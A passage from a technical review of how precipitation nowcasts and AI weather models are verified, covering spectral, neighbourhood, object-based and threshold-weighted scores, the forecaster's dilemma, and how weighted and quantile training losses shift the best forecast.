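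A forecast can also have too much variation. Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast with a loss that preserves amplitude. At long lead times, the new version had more small-scale variation than the real atmosphere, so they placed its effective resolution where the excess began, at about 160 km. An earlier version, trained only on single six-hour steps, had an even larger excess and an effective resolution of about 450 km. A test for missing variation alone would have passed both versions at these scales.

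The spectrum's more serious limitation is that it contains no information about position. Moving a storm changes where the crests of its waves lie but not their amplitudes, so forecast A has the same spectrum as the observed map as long as the storm stays clear of the map's edges. Shifting each wave by its own random amount also leaves the spectrum unchanged, though the resulting map may contain nothing that looks like a storm.

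The analyst can fill this gap with coherence, the correlation between forecast and observation at each scale. Write $a_f$ and $a_o$ for the forecast and observed amplitudes at one scale and $c$ for the coherence. Subich and colleagues split the squared error into two parts:

$$(a_f-a_o)^2 + 2\,a_f\,a_o\,(1-c)$$

The first part of the error comes from forecasting too much or too little variation, and the second from putting it in the wrong place. With an observed amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.5, a forecast with the same amplitude has errors of 0 and 1. Halving the forecast's amplitude changes them to 0.25 and 0.5. The total falls from 1 to 0.75, but reporting the parts separately shows that the improvement came from blurring.

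Some measures of sharpness work directly on the image. *Measuring Sharpness of AI-Generated Meteorological Imagery* (Ebert-Uphoff, Ver Hoef and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI-generated weather images often look too blurry to be realistic, partly because of how convolutional networks represent uncertainty.

A simple measure of sharpness adds up the differences in rain rate between neighbouring cells. The total is 1,600 for the observed storm, 800 for the smear and 0 for the empty map. But it is also 1,600 for the misplaced storm, and random speckle would score even higher, so a sharpness measure needs to be used with a measure of accuracy.

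The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to combine the two. It compares the mean, variability and correlation of forecast and observation within small windows. Antonio shows that, when the correlation is positive and everything else stays equal, reducing the variability cannot raise a score of this form. In practice, other things change too. On SEVIR, the network MIMO-VP had a higher SSIM than DiffCast (0.682 against 0.654), but a much worse LPIPS and a CSI of only 0.028 at the highest threshold, against 0.075. Dry windows may explain this, because a forecast that leaves them empty matches them perfectly, while a few false specks of rain lower the score.

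### The fractions skill score

The fractions skill score (FSS) gives credit for near misses. Roberts and Lean, in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*, introduced it for weather models with a grid spacing of about 1 km. The evaluator marks every cell above a threshold with a 1 and every other cell with a 0, then calculates the share of 1s in a square of $n$ by $n$ cells around each cell. With $O$ for the observed shares and $M$ for the forecast shares,

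$$\text{FSS}(n) = 1-\frac{\sum (O-M)^2}{\sum O^2+\sum M^2}$$

where the sums run over the whole map. The score is 0 when the two sets of shares never overlap.

Suppose a single row of cells has heavy rain observed in one cell and forecast in the next. Compared cell by cell, the sum of squared differences and the denominator are both 2, so the FSS is 0. With a window three cells wide, each rainy cell becomes a run of three cells with a share of 1/3, and the two runs overlap in two cells. The squared differences add up to 2/9 and the denominator to 6/9, so the FSS is 0.67. In general, for a narrow band of rain displaced by $D$ cells, the FSS is $1-D/n$ once the window, $n$ cells wide, is wider than the displacement. It reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement.

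Roberts and Lean used this to find the scale at which a forecast becomes useful. They compared British weather models with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km on ten days with convection in the summers of 2003 and 2004. The 1 km model had the highest score at scales above about 10 to 15 km. It reached acceptable skill at scales of around 40 to 70 km, which was 10 to 20 km smaller than the 12 km model needed. Cell-by-cell scores would have hidden much of this advantage, because detailed storms in slightly wrong places incur the double penalty.

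The FSS ignores how the rain is arranged inside the window and how far it exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 20 mm/h, a forecast of 21 mm/h scores the same as one of 100 mm/h. The FSS can also stay high when the amount of heavy rain is wrong. A forecast with only half the observed number of heavy-rain cells still scores 0.8 once the window covers the whole map.

Forecasting too many events can even raise the FSS. Antonio derives the number of events that maximises the FSS when the forecast's variability and its correlation with the observations stay fixed. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the shares equals the observed mean, forecasting 30% too many events raises the FSS from 0.75 to 0.77. With no correlation, forecasting 73% too many raises it from 0.50 to 0.58.

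Antonio therefore recommends percentile thresholds, which compare, for example, the wettest 1% of cells in each map. They remove the bias in the number of events but hide errors in intensity. A forecast with exactly a tenth of the observed rain in every cell would have a perfect FSS at every percentile, so the evaluator needs to report frequency bias separately.

The FSS also rewards blur slightly. Antonio finds that, at a correlation of 0.5, reducing the variability of the shares raises the FSS by at most about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for the Brier divergence skill score, a related score that measures squared error against an independent reference forecast. In the Swedish test, FlowCast had the best FSS and the best CRPS, which Ling and colleagues attribute to a preference for smooth fields. Its FSS was 0.012 higher than ForeSay's, a difference about the size of the effect Antonio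 found.

Many evaluators consider a forecast useful if its FSS reaches a target just above 0.5. Roberts and Lean derived this target from a map that gives every cell the same probability of rain, so a forecast with no spatial detail can meet it. Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, propose a more robust criterion, which is that the forecast must do better than a random one.

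The window size also needs reporting. *Enhancing Heavy Rain Nowcasting with Multimodal Data* (2025) notes that larger windows smooth out differences and often give higher scores.

Other neighbourhood methods allow different errors. In upscaling, the evaluator averages both maps over larger blocks before comparing them. Ebert's *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* explains that a forecast is useful under this method if it has the same average as the observations, which suits a hydrologist interested in a whole catchment. The smear passes this test perfectly because it and the observed storm both average 10 mm/h over its 20 by 20 block.

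*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) instead expands every event in both maps with a window 11 cells wide and then calculates the CSI. This removes much of the double penalty, but it can count isolated specks as a whole storm. If a forecast shows heavy rain only in the four corner cells of the 10 by 10 storm, the expanded specks cover the same area as the expanded storm. The neighbourhood CSI is then a perfect 1, although the forecast misses 96 of the 100 storm cells.

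### Object-based scores

An object-based method first identifies each connected area of rain as an object, then compares properties such as size, intensity and position. SAL, one of the best-known methods, gives three numbers, all of which are zero for a perfect forecast:

- Structure compares the size and flatness of the objects and is positive when the forecast objects are too broad or too flat.
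- Amplitude compares the total rain on the two maps.
- Location compares the centres of mass of the rain, and how far the objects lie from those centres.

The structure score detects the smear by comparing how spread out the rain is in the forecast and the observations. For a single object, this spread is the total rain divided by the peak rate, which is 100 for the observed storm and 400 for forecast C. The score is the difference between these values divided by their average, or 1.2 out of a possible 2. The amplitude score is zero because the total rain is correct, and the location score is zero if the smear is centred on the storm. If forecast A puts the storm 50 km away, its structure and amplitude scores are perfect and its location score is 0.35. SAL therefore measures blur and displacement separately, while MSE combines them into one number.

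A forecast can get three zeros even when it puts no storm in the right place. Suppose two identical storms lie east and west of a point, and the forecast puts them north and south of it at the same distance. The shapes, the total rain, the centre of mass and the storms' distances from that centre all match. The results also depend on the rule for drawing the edge of an object, since a blurred forecast may merge several storms into one.

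Some object-based methods pair each forecast storm with an observed one. Roberts and Lean point out that the forecast must be good enough to make the pairs clear. When it is, the comparison can show what a model gets wrong about particular kinds of storm.

In *CLGAN*, Ji, Gong and colleagues trained a network for Guizhou in southwest China against a second network, as Reulen and Mehrkanoon did with GA-SmaAt-GNet. They tested the Guizhou network with root mean squared error, CSI, FSS and object-based diagnostics. They report that it outperformed its competitors on threshold scores and object-based diagnostics, but they do not list root mean squared error among its gains.

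### What current benchmarks report

Several recent studies still pair an average error with threshold scores. *Temporal Context Conditioning for Seasonality-Aware Precipitation Nowcasting of High-Intensity Rainfall* trains and scores with MSE, and adds threshold scores that extend to heavy rain. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon report MSE and MAE but treat the CSI as their main measure of rain events. *MAD-SmaAt-GNet* (2026) also trains and scores with MSE, and uses a threshold of 0.5 mm/h to match earlier work. Moderate blur may even improve the CSI at that threshold.

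Studies on the large shared datasets report a wider range of scores. *Extending Precipitation Nowcasting Horizons via Spectral Fusion* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the CSI at several thresholds and the Heidke skill score, which measures how much better a forecast is than chance. *RainDiff* (2025) adds SSIM, LPIPS and a pooled CSI, which merges cells into larger blocks before counting hits. *Extreme Weather Nowcasting via Local Precipitation Pattern Prediction* (2026) explains that the ordinary CSI overrates blurred forecasts and that the gap between the pooled and ordinary versions grows as forecasts get sharper. *FlowCast* (2025) reports the CRPS, the pooled CSI, and the FSS over areas of 16 by 16 km. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) relies mainly on CSI and FSS.

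Many of these studies average the CSI over all thresholds, which can again hide how well a forecast predicts heavy rain, because the values for light rain are much larger. On SEVIR, FlowCast has a slightly higher average CSI than PercpCast, another network (0.351 against 0.349), but PercpCast leads at the highest threshold (0.102 against 0.064). The FlowCast study avoids this problem by reporting the highest thresholds separately.

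Some developers also report power spectra. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025) uses the power spectrum as one of three complementary measures. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* combines spectra with neighbourhood scores.

Even a wide set of scores may not identify one best forecast. In *Pointwise is Pointless?*, Miralles, Mile and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting network for the Nordic countries on radar maps and at weather stations, measuring displacement and amplitude errors separately. Adding data from private weather stations improved the forecasts at the stations but did not consistently improve the rain map. Satellite data reduced some errors at the stations but could also make rain start too early in the versions that gave a single forecast.

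## Why scoring only the storms misleads, and what warnings need

Dry cells and light rain dominate average error, so an evaluator might compute the error only in cells where heavy rain fell. In the storm example, with its 30% chance of 40 mm/h, the forecast of 12 mm/h then has a squared error of 784 whenever the storm hits, while a forecast of 40 mm/h has none. But a forecaster could also get zero error by predicting 40 mm/h everywhere, every day, without using radar data, because the score excludes the occasions when the storm misses.

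### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time, and an honest forecaster looks incompetent.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases. Each outcome $Y$ is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, with a variance of 1/3, and random noise with a variance of 2/3. Both average zero. The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$ and states it, the "unconditional" forecaster always states zero, and the "extremist" states $\mu + 2.5$, which is too high in 99.9% of cases. The last two columns cover only outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%:

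| Forecaster | MSE, all cases | MAE, all cases | MSE, top 5% | MAE, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.64 | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 2.51 | 1.61 | 1.16 |

The extremist's squared error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all cases, but the extremist scores better on both measures in the top 5% of cases.

The reason is regression to the mean, since the highest outcomes are partly due to noise. Among all cases with the outcome $y$, the perfect forecast averages

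$$E[\mu \mid Y=y] = \tfrac{1}{3}\,y$$

The forecast falls short by 1.33 when the outcome is 2 and by 2 when the outcome is 3. So a forecast can underestimate every extreme, and the largest ones most, even if its maker could not have removed any of the error.

This matters for a current dispute about global AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. They concluded that the models were structurally limited in extrapolating beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the mean would show the same pattern on cases selected because they broke records. This evidence therefore can't settle whether the models can extrapolate.

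The distortion depends on how predictable the outcome is. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extremes too. Storm-only scores should therefore be less misleading for forecasts five minutes ahead than for those an hour ahead, when a storm's position is much less certain.

Scoring only the extremes can give odd results with real forecasts too. Lerch and colleagues scored four economic models only on the quarters when US inflation was highest. All four seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

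When only storms are scored, a forecaster minimises expected squared error by forecasting the mean of the outcomes above the storm threshold, however unlikely those outcomes are. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) describes a weather agency that asks for the mean hourly rainfall but tests only the hours with at least 20 mm. Suppose a forecaster thinks an hour has a 99% chance of being dry and a 1% chance of 30 mm. The honest forecast is 0.3 mm, but forecasting 30 mm gives the best expected score.

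### Grouping cases by the forecast

Averaging the outcomes that followed each forecast value gives a fairer check for bias. In the simulation, it reverses the impression given by the extremes:

| Forecaster | Average forecast when the outcome is 2 | Average outcome when the forecast is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2 |
| Extremist | 3.17 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, the extremist is slightly closer to the truth. The right-hand column shows a bias of 2.5, which would be the same at any other forecast value. The right-hand column's comparison is fairer because the forecaster knows the forecast when issuing it but doesn't know the outcome. It also includes false alarms, since it counts every case with that forecast, whether or not a storm followed.

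An evaluator can group a rain network's cells into bands by forecast rain rate, such as 8 to 12 mm/h. If the network was trained on MAE, the evaluator should check whether about half the observations in each band fall below their forecasts, instead of comparing averages.

Passing this check doesn't make a forecast useful. The unconditional forecaster in the simulation also passes, because it always forecasts zero and the outcomes average zero. If a network never forecasts more than 15 mm/h, there are no forecasts above that rate to check.

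Selecting cases by their forecast also lets developers game a comparison between two systems. In Taggart's example, if the agency tests only the hours when system A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid any comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm. If the agency instead tests the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than A's.

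### When the smooth forecast is the right one

A smooth forecast is correct when the goal is to predict the mean. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to defend AI models trained on squared error. Their muted extremes result from estimating the mean and are not in themselves a fault.

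Their strongest evidence comes from a physical model that the European weather centre ECMWF runs once at high resolution and also as an ensemble, a set of forecasts each meant as one possible outcome. When record heat occurred in 2022, the single run was warmer than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, and its error on those records was much lower. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, since a single run does not shrink towards the mean. An evaluator who looked only at the records would have concluded that averaging made the forecast worse.

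For rain, the defence applies only when the forecast is actually the mean and the user needs the expected amount of water. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning needs a different quantity.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Suppose a road underpass has a 20% chance of 50 mm/h of rain and an 80% chance of staying dry. It floods above 30 mm/h. Closing and protecting it costs 10, and a flood without protection costs 100.

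The mean forecast is 10 mm/h and the median is zero, so an operator who acts only when the forecast exceeds 30 mm/h would not act on either. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 100 = 20, while protecting the underpass would have cost 10. Over a hundred such occasions, never protecting it costs 2,000 and always protecting it costs 1,000. With perfect foresight, the operator would protect it only for the twenty floods, at a cost of 200.

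In general, with a protection cost $C$, a loss $L$ and a probability $p$ of exceeding the flood level, the operator should protect when

$$p\,L > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Here the limit is 10%. The operator can't get the same result by lowering the trigger on the mean map to 10 mm/h, because the map also shows 10 mm/h when steady rain is certain to fall at that rate, and such rain can't flood the underpass.

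Taggart notes that in simple cost-loss decisions like this one, the best single-valued forecast is a quantile. The chance of exceeding the flood level is above $C/L$ exactly when the quantile at level $1 - C/L$ is above the flood level. This operator needs the 90% quantile, which is 50 mm/h, so the operator protects the underpass. Another operator with the same flood risk but a protection cost of 30 needs the 70% quantile, which is zero. That operator is right to do nothing, because protection would cost more than the expected loss of 20. Both operators can make the right decision from a stated flood probability of 20%, but no single rain map can serve them both.

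Exaggerated forecasts fail this test badly. Suppose the threat arises on five days in a hundred and the other days are certain to stay dry. Protecting only on those five days costs 50, and never protecting costs 100 on average. A forecaster who predicts 50 mm/h every day has a storm-only error of zero, but an operator who believes those forecasts protects on all hundred days and spends 1,000.

The calculation assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and that people respond to every warning. When the forecast chance is 20%, four warnings in five are false alarms, and the benefit shrinks if people begin to ignore the warnings. Ravuri and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate the economic value of their generated forecasts.

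### Splitting the error at a threshold

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to stress extremes when scoring single-valued forecasts without creating the dilemma. Taggart found one. He splits squared error at a threshold $a$ into two scores, $S_1 + S_2$, each of which is still consistent for the mean. For a forecast $f$ and an observation $y$, the upper part is

$$S_2(f,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{both below } a\\ (y-a)^2 & f<a\le y\\ (f-a)^2+2(f-a)(a-y) & y<a\le f\\ (f-y)^2 & \text{both at or above } a\end{cases}$$

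The evaluator computes this part of the squared error for every case, including the dry ones. It excludes errors entirely below the threshold, counts misses only from the threshold upwards, and still penalises false alarms. $S_1$ is the rest of the squared error.

Taggart splits the quantile score in a similar way. Above the threshold, it becomes the ordinary quantile score after the evaluator has raised every forecast and observation below $a$ to $a$. These are the expected scores for the underpass, with the threshold at 30 mm/h:

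| Forecast (mm/h) | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, storms only | $S_2$ | 90% quantile score above 30 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 400 | 1,600 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,280 | 1.6 |

The storm-only error favours 50 mm/h whatever the chance of a storm. $S_2$ removes that incentive, but it still doesn't favour the forecast the operator needs. The mean is 10 mm/h, so any forecast below 30 mm/h does equally well. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object to using Taggart's squared error to compare AI and physical models because it arguably favours models trained to predict the mean.

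The quantile score does favour 50 mm/h, for the same reason that protection is worthwhile. Compared with perfect foresight, an unnecessary closure wastes 10 and a missed flood wastes 90, which is the 100 lost minus the 10 that protection would have cost. The 90% quantile score weights forecasts that are too high and too low in the same ratio, 0.1 to 0.9. Taggart shows that each of these scores averages this kind of waste over users with different thresholds. Setting $a$ at 30 mm/h leaves out the users who act at lower rain rates.

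A split score can also show differences that don't appear in the overall error. Taggart simulated two systems with mean squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, too close to separate statistically. Above a threshold of 10, their scores were 3.53 and 1.36, so the second was clearly better for high values. He also compared two sets of daily rainfall forecasts for Sydney, with full weight on amounts above 42.2 mm. One day ahead, one system had better forecasts of the 90% quantile and the other of the 25% quantile, so which system is better for heavy rain depends on the quantile requested.

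### Threshold-weighted CRPS

For forecasts that give probabilities, the usual choice is the threshold-weighted CRPS. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the rain rate is at most $z$, and let $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ be 1 if the observation $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $w(z)$ is a weight that the evaluator chooses. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS. With a weight of 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it, the score is the ordinary CRPS after the evaluator has replaced every value below $t$ by $t$.

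For the underpass, let $t$ be 30 mm/h and suppose a forecaster gives a probability $q$ to the 50 mm/h storm. The score is $20(1-q)^2$ if the storm comes and $20q^2$ if it doesn't. With a true probability of 0.2, the expected score is

$$20\,\big[(q-0.2)^2+0.16\big]$$

The honest forecast of 20% scores 3.2, where lower is better, while forecasting no storm scores 4 and forecasting a certain storm scores 16. If only the occasions when the storm came were counted, the certain forecast would score a perfect 0 and the honest one 12.8. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster also gets the best weighted score (0.018), and the extremist does far worse (0.575). But the weighted score hardly separates the perfect forecaster from the one who knows nothing about the individual case (0.019), although the ordinary CRPS separates them clearly (0.46 against 0.57).

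The threshold determines what the score measures. Metzl and colleagues set it at 10 dBZ for radar nowcasts because otherwise differences between values that all mean "no echo" dominate the CRPS in dBZ. With the Hong Kong constants, 10 dBZ is about 0.3 mm/h, so their version of the score separates skill in forecasting rain from skill in dry areas. A test of flood warnings would need a much higher threshold.

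If the forecast is a single map, the threshold-weighted CRPS reduces to absolute error on the clipped values, and the double penalty returns. For the underpass, a forecast of 10 mm/h scores 4 and a forecast of 50 mm/h scores 16, where lower is better. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast with HRRR, a physical model with a 3 km grid, over 32 months of six-hour rainfall at American weather stations, above a threshold that rain exceeds only 1% of the time. Point by point, the smoother GraphCast also scored better at every lead time, although it forecast heavy rain far less often than the stations recorded it.

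Loveday and Hertneky then treated all the forecast values around a station as equally likely outcomes for that station, which gives credit for near misses. Over areas of similar size, HRRR scored better than GraphCast at short lead times but not at longer ones. So part of GraphCast's apparent advantage came from comparing the forecasts at single points.

Biegert and colleagues use another method to convert single-valued forecasts into probabilities. They fit the distribution of outcomes that followed each forecast value, requiring that a higher forecast never reduce the probability of exceeding any given rainfall amount. If downpours have often followed forecasts of 10 mm/h, such a forecast becomes a useful warning sign, even though it looks too low. On this test, GraphCast scored better than ECMWF's high-resolution run for daily rainfall above the monthly record, especially at short lead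 times. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same cases they scored, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how well they would perform in use.

### How few storms a test set holds

Even a sound score can mislead when the test contains too few storms. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 100 independent occasions. There is a 37% chance that it never happens during the test. If it doesn't, a forecaster who gave it zero probability beats one who correctly gave it 1%. Lerch and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of weighted scores. When few or no observations exceed the threshold, the forecast that gives the least probability to extremes scores best.

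Van Velthoven and colleagues found a related problem with record heat in 2022. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time over the world's land exceeded the old record by more than two local standard deviations, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS 60.9% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, but its ordinary CRPS on those 28 cases was 17.9% worse.

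Those two results don't contradict each other. Scoring only the 28 cases runs into the forecaster's dilemma, and ECMWF's ensemble gave such extreme heat about eight times the probability its frequency justified. WeatherNext 2 gained by raising fewer false alarms, which is a real improvement but not evidence that it forecasts extremes better when they occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore report the contributions from events and non-events separately.

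Forecasts of heavy rain are probably harder to test than forecasts of heat, because heavy rain is patchier. Wessel and colleagues warn that sample size may limit the evaluation of extreme rainfall, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) leaves that evaluation to future work because the data are sparse. Radar provides far more data, but one storm fills many neighbouring map cells and several successive maps, so an evaluator should judge how much evidence a test contains by counting separate storms.

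Researchers disagree about how much weighting helps with so few events. In the simulations of Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were not consistently better than unweighted ones at detecting the better of two forecasts. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that the simulations left out the case where weighting is useful, when a forecast does well in the range of interest and badly elsewhere. For example, a nowcast that handles downpours well could be rejected on an unweighted score because it handles drizzle poorly.

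The choice of threshold also lets developers favour their own model. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) includes a simulation in which a forecaster who knows only the long-term climate could beat an exaggerating rival by reporting results for only the highest thresholds. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) recommends that the forecast's users choose the weights. For rain, the warning levels already in force are an obvious choice if the test contains enough storms above them.

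No threshold solves the problem for the very rarest rain. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves that no proper score (one whose expected value is best for an honest forecast) can reliably distinguish forecasts that differ only in the far extremes. A forecast can score almost as well as the true distribution and still be badly wrong about the chance of a downpour larger than any in the archive.

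## What changing the training loss can and cannot repair

Training a network on a loss other than average error can make it forecast more heavy rain. The new loss can change which forecast is best, or it can help the network get closer to the forecast that was already best. Neither effect can supply information about a storm's path that the inputs lack. Published comparisons rarely separate the two effects, so it helps to work out the ideal forecast under each loss before looking at the test results.

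### Weighted losses

The most direct change is to multiply the error in each cell by a weight that grows with the observed rain. Shi, Gao and colleagues introduced "balanced" versions of MSE and MAE for nowcasting in 2017, according to van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon.

With a weight $w(Y)$, the expected loss is $E[w(Y)(f-Y)^2]$. Its slope with respect to the forecast is $2E[w(Y)(f-Y)]$, which is zero when

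$$f = \frac{E[w(Y)\,Y]}{E[w(Y)]}$$

This is still a mean, but of an altered distribution that gives heavy outcomes more probability than they really have. Take the weight $w(y)=\min(1+y,\,24)$, with $y$ in mm/h, so that a dry cell counts once and a cell with 23 mm/h or more counts 24 times. For the storm cell with its 30% chance of 40 mm/h, the best forecast is

$$\frac{0.3\times 24\times 40}{0.3\times 24+0.7\times 1} = \frac{288}{7.9} = 36.5 \text{ mm/h}$$

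A network that minimises this loss treats the 30% chance as if it were 91%. Smaller chances grow even more in proportion:

| Chance of 40 mm/h | Best forecast, MSE | Best forecast, weighted MSE | Best forecast, weighted MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 22.3 | 40 |
| 10% | 4 | 29.1 | 40 |
| 30% | 12 | 36.5 | 40 |

At a 30% chance, the weighted forecasts for a hundred one-hour occasions total about 3,650 mm, but only 1,200 mm falls. Their expected ordinary squared error is 934, compared with 336 for the unweighted forecasts. Weighted MAE produces a more abrupt change because its best forecast is the median of the altered distribution, which jumps from no rain to the full 40 mm/h once the chance passes 1 in 25.

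Gneiting remarks that weighted scores are consistent for quantities that "adapt to the weighting in peculiar ways". For his simulated asset value, dividing the absolute error by the forecast raises the best forecast from 0.455 to 2.366 times the day's variance. Multiplying the absolute error by the outcome instead has the same effect.

The distortion can be useful. For the underpass with its 20% chance of 50 mm/h, the best forecast under the weighted loss is 43 mm/h, so the operator could tell this threat from steady rain of 10 mm/h. The mean map shows 10 mm/h in both cases. But a user cannot read a probability or an expected amount from the 43, because it mixes how likely the storm is with how heavy it would be, in proportions that depend on the developer's weights.

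Nor does weighting bring back the shape of a storm. Take the round storm that peaks at 60 mm/h, with a position error of 6 km in each direction after an hour, and let the weight be simply $1+y$:

| | Actual storm | MSE forecast | Weighted MSE forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (mm/h) | 60 | 12 | 32 |
| Area above 10 mm/h (km²) | 101 | 52 | 820 |
| Area above 30 mm/h (km²) | 39 | 0 | 79 |

The weighted map is wetter than before but just as smooth. It shows heavy rain again, but as a broad patch that has half the peak of the actual storm and eight times the area above 10 mm/h.

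All this follows from weighting by the outcome. A weight that depends only on what the forecaster already knows, such as the rain in the latest radar map, leaves the mean as the best forecast in every situation. It only changes which situations the network fits most closely, so developers could use it to emphasise storms without introducing a wet bias.

The network for Mumbai in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* uses much milder weights, rising from 1 below 15 dBZ to 2.5 at 35 dBZ and above. Its loss also includes terms for structural similarity and for exceeding thresholds. At 90 minutes, its forecast echoes of at least 20 dBZ covered 1.23 times the observed area, but those of at least 30 dBZ covered only 0.49 times the observed area.

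This is probably partly because the network's squared error is computed on normalised dBZ. For the storm cell, weights of 1 and 2.5 on the dBZ scale raise the best forecast only from 0.5 to 1.9 mm/h, far below the mean of 12 mm/h. The study has no version trained on plain MSE, so it doesn't show how much the weights helped.

### Quantile loss

A quantile loss also raises the target, but to a value with a stated probability of being exceeded. The 95% quantile is the rain rate that the outcome should exceed only one time in twenty. The network learns it by minimising the quantile score, also called pinball loss, at the 95% level.

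Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon tested this by training one network, SmaAt-UNet, with three different losses. The network takes 18 Dutch radar maps covering 90 minutes and predicts the next 12, up to an hour ahead. One version minimised MSE and another MAE. The third produced three maps for each lead time, for the 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles, and minimised a weighted sum of their pinball losses. The versions differed only in the loss and the number of output maps. They trained each version five times on data from 2016 to 2018, kept the run with the lowest validation loss, and tested it on data from 2019.

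These are the results at 20 mm/h, averaged over lead times. The frequency bias is calculated from POD and FAR and is approximate.

| Output | POD | FAR | CSI | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE-trained | 5.3% | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.4 |
| MAE-trained | 4.4% | 86.5% | 0.036 | 0.3 |
| Median of the quantile version | 7.6% | 79.7% | 0.060 | 0.4 |
| 90% quantile | 28.2% | 85.9% | 0.107 | 2.0 |
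| 95% quantile | 37.6% | 89.0% | 0.096 | 3.4 |

The 95% quantile detected seven times as many heavy-rain cells as the MSE-trained network, but 89% of its alarms were false. That ratio is consistent with a correct 95% quantile, which exceeds 20 mm/h wherever the chance of that much rain is more than 5%. Up to 95% of the cells it marks may therefore be false alarms. An alarm that is right 11% of the time is worth acting on, but only just, for an operator who loses ten times as much from a missed flood as from a closure.

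The 90% quantile has the best CSI, which also fits the theory. At a CSI of 0.107, raising it further means marking every cell with a chance above 0.107/1.107, or 9.7%, and the 90% quantile marks cells with a chance above 10%. For light rain, thresholds this low mark too many cells. At 0.5 mm/h, the 95% quantile caught 98.5% of the rainy cells, but about half of the cells it marked were dry or nearly dry, and its CSI was 0.503, compared with 0.652 for the median.

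The median output also had an 8.6% lower MSE than the network trained on MSE (0.0138 against 0.0151). Unless the gap is sampling noise, the MSE-trained network had not reached the conditional mean, and at least that share of its squared error was avoidable. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that training on the upper quantiles gave the shared layers features that also improved the central forecast. The quantile version had a small advantage because they chose the weights of its three losses by the validation MSE of its median.

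The forecast median also fell short of being a true median. Where a true median exceeds 20 mm/h, at least half of the outcomes should exceed 20 mm/h too, but where the forecast median did, only 20% of outcomes did. At a threshold of 0.5 mm/h the figure was 78%, so the failure is specific to heavy rain, which was rare in the network's training data.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary days because the data include only sequences that end with a mostly wet map. This restriction left 5,734 sequences for training and 1,557 for testing. It selects by outcome, like giving a weight of 1 to sequences that end wet and 0 to the rest. All three versions were therefore trained only on cases where widespread rain persisted, and they would probably forecast too much rain in routine use. The test set also contains few isolated summer storms on otherwise dry maps, which are the hardest storms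 to place.

A quantile map also does not show a storm that could occur, because it gives each cell its own near-worst case and those cases cannot all happen at once. For the round storm with a position error of 6 km, the 95% quantile exceeds 20 mm/h over about 400 km², although the storm itself exceeds that rate over only 62 km². A city can use such a map to see where a downpour is possible, but adding up its cells would greatly overestimate the water reaching a river.

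### Tweedie loss and the Gaussian argument

Hunt proposes replacing squared error with the Tweedie deviance, which comes from a family of distributions whose variance grows as a power $p$ of the mean. For $p$ between 1 and 2, these distributions have a spike at exactly zero and a long upper tail, like rain. The deviance for a forecast $f$ and an observation $y$ is

$$d_p(y,f) = 2\int_f^y \frac{y-t}{t^{\,p}}\,dt$$

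Setting $p=0$ gives squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian with constant variance. Hunt objects that squared error assumes a Gaussian distribution, allows negative rainfall, does not account for the spike at zero, and penalises errors on rare heavy events too little.

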